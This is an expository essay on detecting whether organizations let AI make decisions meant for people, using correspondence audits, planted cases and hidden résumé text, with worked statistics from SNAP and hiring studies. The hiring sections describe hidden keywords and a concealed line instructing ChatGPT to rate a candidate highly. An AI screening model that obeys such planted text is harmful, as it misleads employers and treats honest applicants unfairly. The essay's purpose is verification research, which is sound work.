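# Testing organizations with crafted requests to find out whether AI makes their decisions

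## What test requests are and what they would have to detect

A test request is an application, inquiry, purchase or document that someone sends to an organization to learn something from its response. Researchers have used such requests since the 1960s to find out whether employers discriminate, and companies and regulators send people who pose as customers. The same method might show whether an organization is using artificial intelligence to make a decision that it promised to leave to a person. The problem is also international because treaties on AI have been proposed, though no treaty that reserves decisions for people appears to be in force.

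Suppose a US benefits office receives a claim for food aid. The applicant, a mother of two, reports earning $1,450 a month. Her latest wage slip shows $2,900, and a letter from her employer explains that payroll missed a month and then paid two at once. Anyone who reads the letter can see that the claim is in order. The office works under a human-decision rule, meaning a rule or promise that a person, not AI, will make a given kind of decision. A tester invented the mother and her employer to find out whether a person really weighs the evidence.

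The claim is imaginary, but the rule resembles a real one in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. *Program administration and personnel requirements*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, allows only state employees under a merit system (in effect, civil servants) to interview and certify applicants, with exceptions for disaster victims and a few other groups. *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), from the federal agency in charge, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, lists decisions on eligibility and benefit levels among the tasks reserved for these employees. The agency wrote its guidelines after private contractors had caused losses, not with AI in mind.

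The agency has since had to work out how the rule applies to software. Its memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists a program in Georgia that prepares some renewals of benefits but leaves certification to a state employee, and one in Texas that automatically sends a notice of adverse action to a one-person household when official records show that the person has died. A tester who did not know about these programs would report violations where there are none. The rule may also change. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), the agency announced that it was reviewing the staffing requirement and invited states to propose trials with other personnel.

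### The parts of a test

Before sending anything, the tester has to decide what to send, what to randomize, what to record and how to draw a conclusion. In the food-aid example, the tester sends the form, the wage slip and the letter, and randomly assigns each office either the version with the double payment or the one with a plain wage slip for $1,450. Both versions should receive the same award. If offices refuse the double-payment version clearly more often, the cause is how they handled those documents, not something like the applicant's address.

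The tester records the award, the date and wording of the reply, and any follow-up questions. The tester then draws a conclusion using a rule written down beforehand, such as how many wrong refusals will count as evidence, because a tester who picks the rule after reading the replies can find a violation in almost any set of them.

This kind of experiment is called a correspondence audit. The experimenter sends fictitious written applications that differ in one randomized feature and compares the replies. The double-payment claim is also a planted case, which is a case with a known right answer placed among real ones to see whether the decision maker notices it. A marker is a randomly chosen phrase or feature that should appear in a response only if a machine processed the request. Its purpose is narrower because it does not show who made the decision.

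### Three ways for AI to take part in a decision

AI could enter the food-aid decision at different points. Under full automation, software reads the claim, sets the award and sends the letter, and nobody at the office looks at it. Under routine approval, software recommends a refusal and a caseworker confirms it, as they do every recommendation. With AI drafting, a caseworker reads the file and decides, then a language model writes the letter.

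A human-decision rule forbids full automation. To be meaningful, it must also forbid routine approval, because the software has settled the matter before the caseworker clicks to approve it. Both are automated judgment, meaning that software settles the substance of the decision, whether or not a person formally signs it. A human-decision rule permits AI drafting because the person still makes the judgment. Some rules are stricter, such as a conference ban on any use of AI in reviewing papers.

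Laws draw the line in different places. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that the right to an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They expect most uses of AI to fall outside that category, and the public to learn little about what the people involved do. The EU's directive on platform work has stricter wording. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. According to the legal database Lexis+, member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Anyone testing compliance with the directive would still have to decide how much thought a person must give a decision for it to count as theirs.

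Routine approval is the hardest to detect. Full automation tends to leave traces, such as replies at three in the morning or a thousand decisions on a day when four people were at work. A decision that a caseworker merely approved carries a real employee's name and goes out during office hours, and the employee would tell an inspector, quite possibly in good faith, that they had made it themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how this happens. People who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. They accept suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias), and they agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Routine approval can therefore develop without any manager ordering staff to break the rule.

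Agreement with the software also proves little, because an attentive caseworker and an inattentive one both agree with it when it is right. They differ only when it is wrong, so the tester needs cases that the software gets wrong and an attentive person gets right. The double-payment claim would be such a case if the office used a crude program that compares two numbers. But a current language model would probably interpret the employer's letter as well as any caseworker, in which case the tester would learn nothing from the claim about who decided.

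### Testing compared with watching

Passive observation means inferring how an organization decides from what it already produces, without sending it anything. Michigan's food-aid program illustrates how much this can reveal. The state uses an AI tool to look for errors before it approves a case. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that 17,500 reviews in three months found $150,000 in potential payment errors. The department's chief operating officer described the tool to state senators as help for employees who go through cases line by line, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake quotes a spokesperson as saying that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision."

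All of this is compatible both with caseworkers who judge each case and with caseworkers who approve whatever the tool shows them. The ACLU of Michigan, in *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), called the extent of the tool's role "murky" and filed a public-records request. Among other things, it asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. This matters because a caseworker who sees only a flag has little to check it against. But the records would at best show the department's procedure, not whether caseworkers follow it. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) describes the same difficulty in Medicaid, the public health insurance program, where patients, clinicians and regulators often cannot see whether meaningful human oversight took place.

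Asking the organization directly is a weak test, because an office that has promised that people will make its decisions has every reason to say that they do. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, explains that researchers use audits mainly where survey and interview questions would draw socially desirable answers.

The advantage of a test request is that the tester knows the right answer. Nevada, which uses software to give potential errors in food-aid cases a risk score, has said that the system has not led to any wrongful denials. An outsider cannot check this from the denials alone without knowing what the applicants really earned, whereas a tester knows what the invented mother earns. The tester also controls how the test claims differ from each other, while real claims differ in many ways. If the first replies are ambiguous, the tester can send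 more claims.

Test requests also have drawbacks. The tester deceives people who have done nothing wrong and takes up time that they owe to real applicants. Convincing documents cost money. The staff may also recognize the test and handle it with more care than ordinary claims ever receive. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* (2021) explains that detection is more likely when the same recipient gets several requests, or when requests come from kinds of people who seldom write to that recipient. In the paper's experiment, detection pushed the measured discrimination toward zero. A verifier's results would be biased in the same way, in favor of the organization being tested. Passive observation avoids these problems, and it can cover every real decision rather than only the cases the tester thought of sending.

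### How often a test would be wrong

A tester can make a false positive, which is a finding of AI use in an organization that kept the rule, or can miss a violation. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a violation when there is one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attentive caseworker wrongly refuses one double-payment claim in ten, while the office's software, and any caseworker who simply follows it, wrongly refuses half. The tester sends ten such claims to an office and reports a violation if the office refuses three or more. An office that follows the rule then has a 7% chance of being falsely accused, and an office that breaks it has a 95% chance of being caught.

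This seems acceptable for one office. If the tester runs the same test on twenty offices that all keep the rule, the chance of falsely accusing at least one is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. The probability of at least one false positive across a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate. The tester can lower it by requiring more wrong refusals before reporting a violation, but then needs more claims to keep the same power.

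| Claims per office | Refusals that count as a violation | False positive, one office | At least one false positive, 20 offices | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 5 or more | 0.2% | 3% | 62% |
| 20 | 7 or more | 0.2% | 5% | 94% |

With ten claims and the stricter threshold, the tester misses more than a third of the offices that break the rule. Sending each office twenty claims solves that problem, but it requires 400 fictitious claims in total and gives the staff more chances to notice a pattern. The arithmetic also holds only if the claims differ enough to count as separate trials. The tester would learn little more from ten near-copies than from one, since software would probably refuse all of them or none.

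However many claims testers send, too many wrong refusals show only that an office makes more mistakes than attentive people would, so careless staff without any AI would fail the test too.

### Where the method comes from

Tests of this sort began in Britain in 1967, when the research institute Political and Economic Planning followed up migrants' complaints of discrimination by employers. It sent matched testers to apply for jobs at the accused firms, as Heath (2019) recounts in *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market*. Fifteen of 40 white testers received an offer or an invitation to apply, compared with 10 of 40 Hungarian testers and only one of 40 West Indian or Asian testers. Including Hungarians made the result much more telling, because a general dislike of foreigners could not explain why they did better than the West Indian and Asian testers.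 The findings helped to persuade the government to pass the Race Relations Act of 1968, which outlawed racial discrimination in employment and housing. Heath had to leave the study out of a later analysis of trends because the institute had tested only firms that someone had accused. Anyone verifying a human-decision rule could likewise test suspected organizations to confirm complaints, but would need a representative sample to find out how common violations are.

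Mystery shopping means posing as an ordinary customer to record how an organization behaves. It grew out of private investigators' checks on the handling of cash at banks and casinos, according to the ABA Journal's *A Sneak Peak*, and Pinkerton's *Demystifying Mystery Shopping* (2014) dates the term to the 1940s. In early programs, shoppers only looked around and took notes. According to the trade magazine Quirk's, this revealed little about how employees deal with customers, and the method became much more useful once shoppers bought something or opened an account. CGAP, which works on financial services for poor people, describes later refinements for regulators, such as giving shoppers different customer profiles and sending them both before and after a reform.

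### Two questions for a verifier

Whether such tests could help verify a treaty depends on whether they reveal more about an organization than passive observation would, and on what permissions they need and from whom.

Testers would need permission for practical as well as legal reasons. State agencies must interview food-aid applicants and check names and Social Security numbers for duplicates, so the invented mother would need a plausible number and somebody to play her on the telephone. A tester probably could not arrange this lawfully without the government's help. An official who played her would need a cover identity, which is a false name or role that an official may lawfully use while testing. Under a treaty, the testing party (the state or body that sends the test requests) would be deceiving organizations in another country, the host state. The host state's laws on fraud and false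 documents would apply unless it had agreed to an exception.

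## Matched job applications that measure how an employer decides

In a correspondence audit, researchers send written applications instead of the live applicants that the British testers used in 1967. This lets them control exactly how the applications differ and send thousands. Bertrand and Mullainathan set the pattern for many later studies with *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, and randomly gave each résumé a name that sounded white or African American. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research center for randomized trials, better qualifications raised callbacks by 30% for applicants with white-sounding names but made no significant difference for those with black-sounding names.

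### From vacancy to comparison

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), used the method to study individual companies, as a verifier would have to. They started from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, and kept 108 that regularly posted entry-level jobs in many parts of the country and had hiring websites suited to the experiment. They aimed to sample 125 vacancies at each company, each in a different county, so that no single manager's habits would dominate the result.

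Software then assembled each applicant by randomly choosing a nearby high school, two or three earlier jobs with local employers, an age and, in half of the cases, a two-year college degree. When a company required a personality test, the researchers supplied answers that would pass.

The name was the feature of most interest. The researchers sent each vacancy up to four pairs of applications, and in each pair they randomly gave one applicant a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The two résumés in a pair differed in other ways too, but the researchers assigned all other features independently of the name, so over thousands of applications the better and worse résumés were spread evenly across both groups.

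The researchers left a day or two between pairs and never used the same name, phone number or email address twice with one company. They recorded whether the company tried to reach the applicant by phone, email or text within 30 days. Across 83,643 applications, companies responded to 25.1% of those with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap that would almost never arise by chance in a sample of that size.

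Passive observation could not have shown this. US agencies often look at the makeup of a company's workforce when deciding whether to investigate it, but the absence of Black employees does not show whether qualified Black applicants applied and were rejected.

### How many applications a test needs

To find a gap of two points, a tester needs a great many applications. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number for each group, n, at a significance level of 5% and a statistical power of 80%:

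n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the callback rates the tester expects in the two groups. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a gap counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to find a significant gap four times out of five, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

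With callback rates of 25% and 23%, the sum in brackets is 0.3646 and the squared gap is 0.0004, so the tester needs about 7,150 applications per group. With rates of 25% and 45%, the sum is 0.435 and the squared gap is 0.04, so the tester needs only about 85 per group.

A researcher studying a whole labor market can spread 14,300 applications over thousands of employers. Nobody could send that many to one organization, least of all a benefits office, without attracting attention. To find out whether AI makes a single organization's decisions, a tester therefore needs a kind of request that people and software treat so differently that 170 applications or fewer are enough.

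The formula also assumes that each application is a separate trial. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent four résumés to each of 9,220 job postings, for a total of 36,880. Because the four answers from one posting tend to resemble each other, they multiplied the number of résumés they needed by 1 + (k − 1) × ICC, where k is the number of résumés per posting and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in callbacks that comes from differences between postings. With k = 4 and a cautious guess of 0.30 for the ICC, the multiplier is 1.9.

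This penalty applies in full when every application to an office carries the same version, as in the food-aid test, which assigned one version to each office. If each office receives both versions, whatever makes the office generous or strict affects both and cancels out in the comparison. However, sending both versions to the same office increases the risk of detection. Braun and colleagues tried to reduce that risk by spreading the four résumés over four to seven days and listing a different university on each.

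### Conclusions about a single company

Each company in the Fortune 500 experiment received at most about 1,000 applications, or 500 per group. By the formula, a sample of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about seven points or more. Sending both kinds of names to every vacancy made the estimates more precise. For the companies that Kline and colleagues singled out, the standard error of the measured gap was between 1.4 and 2.5 points. Even so, a test of one company alone would have 80% power only if its true gap were at least four to seven points, depending on the company, and the average gap was only 2.1 points.

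The researchers therefore used the results for all 108 companies to interpret each one. They first checked whether the companies differed at all, since measured gaps would vary by chance even if every company behaved the same. They took the variance of the measured gaps and subtracted the part due to sampling error, which they estimated from how much the gap varied between vacancies at the same company. The remaining variance corresponded to a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. To check this estimate, they compared each company's gap in one wave of applications with its gap in the others. Chance variation would not carry over from wave to wave, but the companies' gaps were consistent enough across waves to imply a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

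The differences between companies were therefore mostly lasting. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the callbacks that Black applicants lost.

The researchers calculated a p-value for each company to decide which ones to single out. This is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the company treated both groups alike. Thirty-one companies had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about five expected by chance alone. The researchers then limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the companies singled out.

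This required an estimate of how many companies did not discriminate. Such companies have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while companies that discriminate seldom have high ones. About 19 companies had p-values above 0.55, compared with the 49 or so expected if none of the 108 discriminated, so at most 39% of the companies (19 divided by 49) did not discriminate. The 23rd-lowest p-value was 0.0257. About 108 × 0.39 × 0.0257 = 1.1 companies that did not discriminate would have a p-value that low by chance. If the researchers single out the 23 companies with the lowest p-values, they should therefore expect about one mistake, or just under 5% of the 23.

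An agency choosing whom to investigate may accept one mistake in 23. A state that publicly accuses organizations in another state would probably want only a small chance of making even one false accusation, so it would control the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to hold that rate at 5% is to require a p-value below 0.05 divided by 108. Only two companies would meet that standard, going by the p-values Kline and colleagues report.

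The result also depends on how common violations are. The companies differed even more in how they treated men and women, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some favored men and others favored women. But most showed almost no gender gap, and the same procedure singled out only one company. If most organizations follow a rule that humans must make the decisions, a verifier will likewise need stronger evidence against each suspect.

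A verifier would also want to know whether a violation is an organization's practice or one employee's. Kline and colleagues estimated that at least 20% of the vacancies at the 23 companies involved discrimination, which is too many to blame on a few managers.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, later graded 97 of the companies by name. They used only three grades because a finer ranking would have put more companies in the wrong order. With three grades, they expected to have misordered 3.9% of all pairs. The average gap in contact rates was 24% among companies with the worst grade and 3% among those with the best. They cautioned that the grades were not a legal assessment of whether any company had broken the law.

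Neither team asked the employers for permission, because asking would have defeated the purpose. Review boards at two universities ruled that the experiment by Braun and colleagues was not research on human subjects, though the team agreed to keep the employers anonymous. In the United States, the legal standing of organizations that use tests to gather evidence of discrimination is unresolved. Belgium and the European Union have rules for officials who test under a false identity.

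### Rules, discretion and the size of the gap

Kline and colleagues also used the companies' replies to study how they organize hiring. They counted the different phone numbers each company called from, relative to the number of jobs for which it called anyone. Companies that used few numbers, a sign that a central office handles hiring, had much smaller racial gaps. No other company characteristic predicted small gaps as well. The researchers suspect that rules replace the judgment of individual managers at such companies, though they add that centralization may only postpone discrimination to a later stage of hiring. A verifier could study replies in the same way to learn who in an organization answers applicants, which few outsiders would otherwise know.

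Braun and colleagues, who sent résumés in 2016 and 2017, found a related pattern across kinds of jobs. On average, employers called back Black men at a rate 2.1 percentage points lower than white men. The gap was 5.1 points for management jobs and 1.7 for office and administrative support. They suggest that gaps are wider where employers have to judge a résumé by impression than where they can check it against formal criteria.

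The researchers tested this with credentials they had added to the résumés at random. In jobs that leave little to judgment, an internship in sales narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. In jobs that leave much to judgment, the same credentials did not narrow it. This is fairly good evidence, but the researchers could not randomize the jobs, which may differ in other ways. A separate comparison across occupations gave a similar result but relied heavily on a few of them. A test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.15, so the result could be due to chance.

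Given both studies, the size of a gap is a poor sign of AI. A program might produce a small gap because it applies the same criteria to everyone, but people working through a checklist in a central office would produce one too.

### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

Employers judge applicants partly on qualities that no résumé shows, such as reliability. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that these unobserved qualities can create a gap, or hide one, even if the résumés are equally good and the employer considers both groups equally able on average. This can happen if the employer believes that these qualities vary more in one group than in the other.

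Suppose an employer calls back everyone whose overall quality exceeds a threshold, and the résumés in a test put the average of both groups one unit below it. The unobserved part of quality has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.25 in group B. The employer calls back 16% of group A and 21% of group B, because more of group B lies far above its average. If the tester writes better résumés that put both averages one unit above the threshold, the rates become 84% and 79%. The gap reverses even though the employer's opinion of the two groups has not changed.

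In 2012, David Neumark proposed solving this by also varying the quality of the résumés at random. Callbacks rise less steeply with résumé quality in a group whose unobserved qualities vary more. The tester can therefore estimate the difference in spread by comparing how steeply callbacks rise in each group, then remove its effect from the callback gap. The method assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups.

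In the Boston and Chicago experiment, better résumés helped applicants with white-sounding names more, which would fit a wider spread for Black applicants. Employers there called back fewer than one applicant in ten, so the bar was high, and a wider spread would have raised Black applicants' callbacks and made the measured disadvantage smaller than the true one.

Braun and colleagues accept that the gaps they measured mix the two effects. They cite Neumark's point that an audit still captures discrimination as the law defines it, because the employer treated applicants with equal observable qualifications differently. This defense is of little use to a verifier looking for AI, who might take a difference between two employers' gaps as a sign of software when one employer is simply more selective.

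### Person or program

The method's main limit for verifying a human-decision rule is that it shows what an employer responds to, but not whether a person or a program responded. A recruiter who distrusts a name and a program trained on that recruiter's past choices can produce the same gap in responses. To tell them apart, a tester would have to include something in the application that only a machine would react to.

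Experts disagreed about how large a role software played even in the Fortune 500 experiment, which ended in April 2021, before chatbots spread through hiring. Kline thought the role was small, according to TechTarget's *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says*. Companies had responded to about a quarter of the applications, which suggested to him that people had read many of them, and he considered it extremely unlikely that a program would reject applicants by name. The sociologist Donald Tomaskovic-Devey was less sure, noting that screening algorithms were already in use and could react to names together with other details that correlate with them. The callback rate is not conclusive, because an employer can also set a program to invite a quarter of all applicants.

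Kline and colleagues had some indirect evidence about automated screening. Of the 108 companies, 83 ran their hiring websites through an outside provider. Differences between providers accounted for about a tenth of the variation in racial gaps, so the choice of provider had little effect on them. (The article prints 0.1%, but its standard deviations, 0.6 and 1.9 points, give about 10%.) This figure does not show how many companies screened automatically, because one company may use a platform only to collect applications while another uses it to rank them.

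Outside recruiters make the results still harder to interpret. Cowgill and Perkowski (2024), in *Delegation in Hiring*, cite a survey in which 40% of US firms had outsourced some or all of their hiring. In their experiment, they hired 54 recruiters to judge 16 fictitious applications each for a software engineering job, and randomized details of both the hiring manager and the applicants. When deciding on callbacks, the recruiters gave about two-thirds of the weight to how they expected the employer to act and about one-third to how they expected the candidate to act.

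So a missing callback may mean only that a recruiter expected the applicant to turn the job down. If the recruiter leaves that prediction to an AI system, the employer can truthfully say that its managers chose whom to interview, even though software had already removed the test applicant from the list they received.

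## Job applications with text that only a machine reads

A résumé file can contain text that software extracts but a human reader never sees, such as white letters on a white page. Job seekers have used this trick for years. Fortune (2024) describes applicants who add keywords from the job posting in tiny white type, hoping that screening software will rate them higher.

The same trick could measure how many employers use such software. *The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring* proposes a field experiment to do this, funded by the Mack Institute, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The researchers would apply to thousands of jobs and embed the text of the job posting in half of the résumés, where software can read it and people cannot. They would also vary the applicants' race and gender to find out whether screening software treats some groups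 worse. They do not appear to have published any results.

If the résumés with hidden text get more callbacks, software must have influenced some employers' choices, because a person would see no difference. Ordinary hiring records could not show this, because applicants whose résumés resemble the posting tend to be better qualified, and people call them back more often too.

The design could also detect recruiters who approve whatever the software recommends, because the hidden text would affect their decisions through the software but would not affect those of recruiters who judge the visible résumé.

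### From a gap in callbacks to a share of employers

Suppose that a share p of employers screens by machine. At those employers, the hidden text raises the chance of a callback by d on average, and at all others it changes nothing. The difference in callbacks between the two halves of the résumés is then:

gap = p × d

If employers call back 10% of the plain résumés and 13% of those with hidden text, the gap is 0.03. If d is 0.15 in tests of the software, then p = 0.03 / 0.15, or 20%.

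Without a figure for d, the tester can conclude from the gap only that p is at least 3%, since d cannot exceed 1. The true share is probably well above that, because d would be 1 only if the hidden text turned certain rejection into a certain callback. The same gap implies a share of 30% if d is 0.10 and 10% if d is 0.30.

The tester needs about 1,770 applications per group to detect a gap of this size, according to the sample-size formula for résumé audits. That is enough to show that some employers screen by machine, but not to estimate how many. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.9 to 5.1 points, which puts p between 6% and 34%. To estimate p to within five points, the tester would need about 13,900 applications per group, even if d were known exactly.

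To measure d, the tester can run résumés directly through screening software, which engineers call a bench test. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) shows how this might work. The researchers edited the evidence for particular qualifications, such as a line about writing database queries, and left the rest of each résumé unchanged. They had four language models evaluate each of the 210 résumés 20 times, or 16,800 evaluations in all. A tester could likewise have the software evaluate each résumé repeatedly, with and without the hidden posting.

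The result would also depend on the jobs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had language models assess fictitious candidates for 6,007 real entry-level postings, sampled to match the companies in the Fortune 500 experiment. A tester could likewise run the bench test on the same kinds of vacancies as the field experiment.

Even a careful bench test measures only part of d, because it tests whether the software passes a résumé on but not whether the employer then calls. If the hidden text adds 30 percentage points to the chance of being passed on, and recruiters call half of the applicants they receive, d is 0.15. If they call a fifth, d is 0.06. The tester would have to guess how often recruiters call, which products employers use, and in what proportions.

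### What the replies show about one employer

In the example, employers that screen by machine call back 10% of plain résumés and 25% of those with hidden text, while other employers call back 10% of both. Suppose the tester sends one of each to an employer and only the résumé with hidden text gets a callback. This will happen at 22.5% of the employers that screen by machine (0.25 × 0.9) and at 9% of the others (0.1 × 0.9). But there are four times as many of the others, so the probability that this employer screens by machine is only 38%.

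A callback is weak evidence that a machine read the hidden text, because people give callbacks too, whereas a phrase planted in a paper under review can appear in the review itself. To detect a difference between callback rates of 10% and 25% at a single employer, a tester would need to send about 97 applications with the hidden text and 97 without it. Only a company with hundreds of vacancies might receive that many without noticing.

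The experiment is therefore much better at estimating how common machine screening is than at identifying which employers use it. A treaty body could use the experiment to check whether machine screening becomes rarer in an industry after a rule requiring human decisions takes effect, but it would usually need other evidence to accuse a particular employer.

### When employers find the hidden text

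The calculation assumes that hidden text never hurts an applicant, but some recruiters now automatically reject applicants who try to trick their software, according to beSpacific's *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It*, which quotes The New York Times. In The Star's reprint of the article (2025), Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, turned all the text in a résumé black and found a line telling ChatGPT to call the candidate exceptionally well qualified.

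Software finds such text too. Entrepreneur reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup detects it in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Greenhouse, whose hiring platform processes 300 million résumés a year, found it in 1%. Because real applicants already include such text, an employer that discovers a tester's will probably suspect an ordinary applicant rather than an experiment.

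Rejections of this kind can hide machine screening altogether. Suppose some employers that screen by machine reject every résumé with hidden text, which cuts their callback rate for those résumés from 10% to zero, while hidden text raises the rate by 15 percentage points at the other employers that screen by machine. If 60% of machine-screening employers reject hidden text, the two effects cancel out (0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 15), and the tester finds no gap in callbacks, however many employers use software.

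A tester could guard against this by adding a third group of résumés, with hidden text irrelevant to the job. If that group gets fewer callbacks than the plain résumés, employers are finding the text and penalizing it. The difference in callbacks between the two groups with hidden text would then reflect only employers whose software reads the text without rejecting it, so the tester could still calculate a minimum for p.

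### Keyword filters and rankings

A gap in callbacks would show that software processed the résumés, but the software might not be AI in any strong sense. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes early applicant-tracking systems that searched for exact matches with the required skills and scored résumés by how often those terms appeared. A résumé with a hidden copy of the job posting would score highly in such a system.

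Published estimates of how many employers use AI blur the same distinction. The trade publication HR Dive cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use "some form of automation" to filter or rank applicants. Fortune cites a survey from late 2024 in which half of companies used AI in hiring. The hidden-text experiment would measure what employers do instead of what they report, but its result would be closer in meaning to the World Economic Forum's figure than to the survey's.

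Other hidden text could distinguish the types of software. A tester could hide a description that meets the job's requirements but uses none of the posting's terms. A keyword counter would ignore it, while a language model would probably give credit for it, as might a program that compares texts by meaning without making anything like a judgment. A hidden instruction, such as the one Taylor found, would be a more specific test because only a language model could follow it. However, developers train models to resist such instructions, and a host state might regard an attempt to steer an organization's software as tampering, even if it tolerated fictitious applicants.

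The original design may also miss some of the most advanced systems. A capable language model might recognize a pasted job posting and disregard it. A system that works from images of the pages would process only the text visible to a person.

Whether a keyword filter breaks a rule requiring human decisions depends on the rule's wording. If the filter discards applications without anyone opening them, software has decided those cases, and its simplicity doesn't make the applicants any better off. A rule that mentions only AI might still permit such a filter.

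Rankings raise a similar problem. If software ranks the applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the software has in effect rejected everyone else. If the recruiter reads all of the applications in ranked order, a person makes every decision, though perhaps with less attention toward the end. Hidden text could raise callbacks in both cases, so the tester could not tell from a difference in callback rates which process the employer uses.

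### AI evaluators' tastes as a signal

Employers can filter out hidden text, but not the way an application is written. Language models that screen applicants prefer some kinds of writing over others, and a tester could try to use these preferences as a signal that an employer uses AI. Unlike the Wharton design, the studies that measured these preferences were about unfairness to applicants, and none proposed a way to find out whether an employer uses AI. Their results therefore only suggest possible tests.

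In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had several language models produce their own versions, and asked each model to choose between its version and the human one. After they controlled for quality, major models' bias toward their own text ranged from 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

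Even an advantage this large would be a weak signal in the field. Suppose a fifth of employers screen with the same model the tester used, they call back 10% of human-written résumés, and the full 60% advantage carries over to callbacks. Those employers would call back 16% of the résumés the model wrote, but the gap across all employers would be only 1.2 percentage points. The tester would need about 10,300 applications per group to detect it.

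Employers could also weaken the signal without meaning to evade a test. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference by 17% to 63% by instructing the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or by having it vote with smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own writing.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. The researchers ran every evaluation four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations, and compared how the same candidate scored when different models wrote the letter.

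When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, scored 0.53 points below. Once the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used Llama and weaker ones used a model from DeepSeek, about two of the 25 strong candidates still lost their places solely because of which models the candidates used.

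One result from Pagan and colleagues supports the Wharton design. Of the 19 writing features they measured in the letter-only condition, the evaluators most rewarded similarity to the job posting. All nine did so, and the average effect was nearly three times that of readability, the next strongest. But the letters were visible and tailored to real qualifications, so this does not show how much a hidden copy of the posting would help.

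Human readers also respond to an application's style. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that an AI writing tool on an online labor platform made workers' cover letters better tailored to the job and increased callbacks. Employers who recognize AI-written letters may also rate them lower. Human readers could therefore cause a gap in callbacks between two writing styles, but they are much less likely to cause one between applications that differ only in hidden text.

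A tester could try to rule this out by looking for preferences that people are unlikely to share, such as favoring one model's letters over another's when both are equally well written. The evidence for this approach is discouraging because not all models show such preferences. Xu and colleagues found no consistent preference between models in some evaluators. Pagan and colleagues found that some models still favored their own letters when they also saw the CV, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference.

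These preferences also change with each version of a model. When evaluators saw only the letter, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 points above average and its successor GPT-5-mini scored 0.12 below. When they also saw the CV, the order reversed. Pagan and colleagues expect their ranking to shift as companies update or withdraw models, and regard the method as the lasting part of their work. A verifier would have to repeat the bench tests shortly before each round of applications, and would still not know whether an employer had moved to the latest version.

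### Rejections that coincide across employers

If many employers buy software from one vendor, they may all reject the same applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that had applicants play online games and then recommended for or against each person.

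The researchers found that the share of applicants whom the software rejected for every position was higher than it would be if each position's decisions were independent. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the software's average rate, about 3% of people would have been rejected for all four positions and about 0.02% for all ten.

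A tester could send similar applications to many employers and check whether rejections cluster in the same way. Clustering alone would not show that software made the decisions, because human recruiters also tend to agree about who is weak. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and part of the clustering they found came from the vendor's procedure, which reused the same game results for up to 330 days. If every employer used a different AI system, rejections might hardly cluster at all.

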